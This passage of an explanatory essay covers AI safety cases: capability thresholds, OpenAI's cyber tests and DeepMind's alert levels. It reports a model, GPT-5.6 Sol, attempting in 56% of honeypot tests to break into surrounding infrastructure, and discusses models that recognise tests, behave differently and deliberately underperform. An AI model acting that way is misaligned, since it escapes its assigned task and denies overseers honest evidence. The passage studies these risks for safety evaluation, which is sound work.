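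On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, it had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into working attacks. It had also discovered and used two unknown flaws during a test that was supposed to involve 20 known ones. Failing these tests would not have proved that the model was below the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof before taking the extra precautions, it would have gone another 25 days without them.

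Once OpenAI had accepted that the model was capable, it needed evidence about how the model behaves. It built honeypot tests, which tempt a model to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that although honeypots can reveal bad behaviour, they can't prove that a model is trustworthy. A model that recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere, so arguing that a model is trustworthy has the same weakness as arguing that it is incapable.

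Google DeepMind (2025) builds a margin into its framework by applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels. According to ConductAtlas's account of the model's documentation, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber abilities but not the critical level, and Google kept its safeguards active. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments for critical and tracked levels of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities. It also covers deliberate underperformance, which could make the third premise of an inability argument false.

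An alert threshold gives Google enough warning only if models take longer to get from it to the critical level than Google takes to test and respond. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as its supposed precursors, or soon after them.

The Bayesian example helps explain why developers act before they have proof. Suppose leaving a capable model unprotected would cause expected losses 100 times as large as the cost of safeguards that would prevent them. The safeguards are then worth adding whenever the probability that the model is capable is above 1%, and in the example that probability was still 11% after the clean result. However, safeguards also block some legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder defenders more than it ultimately wanted.

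Developers that publish their weights can't rely on precaution in this way. Clymer and colleagues treat secure weights as a prerequisite for control and trustworthiness arguments, since anyone with a copy can remove the restrictions or retrain the model. A developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely on an inability argument, which has to hold against every scaffold and training method that people invent while copies remain in use.
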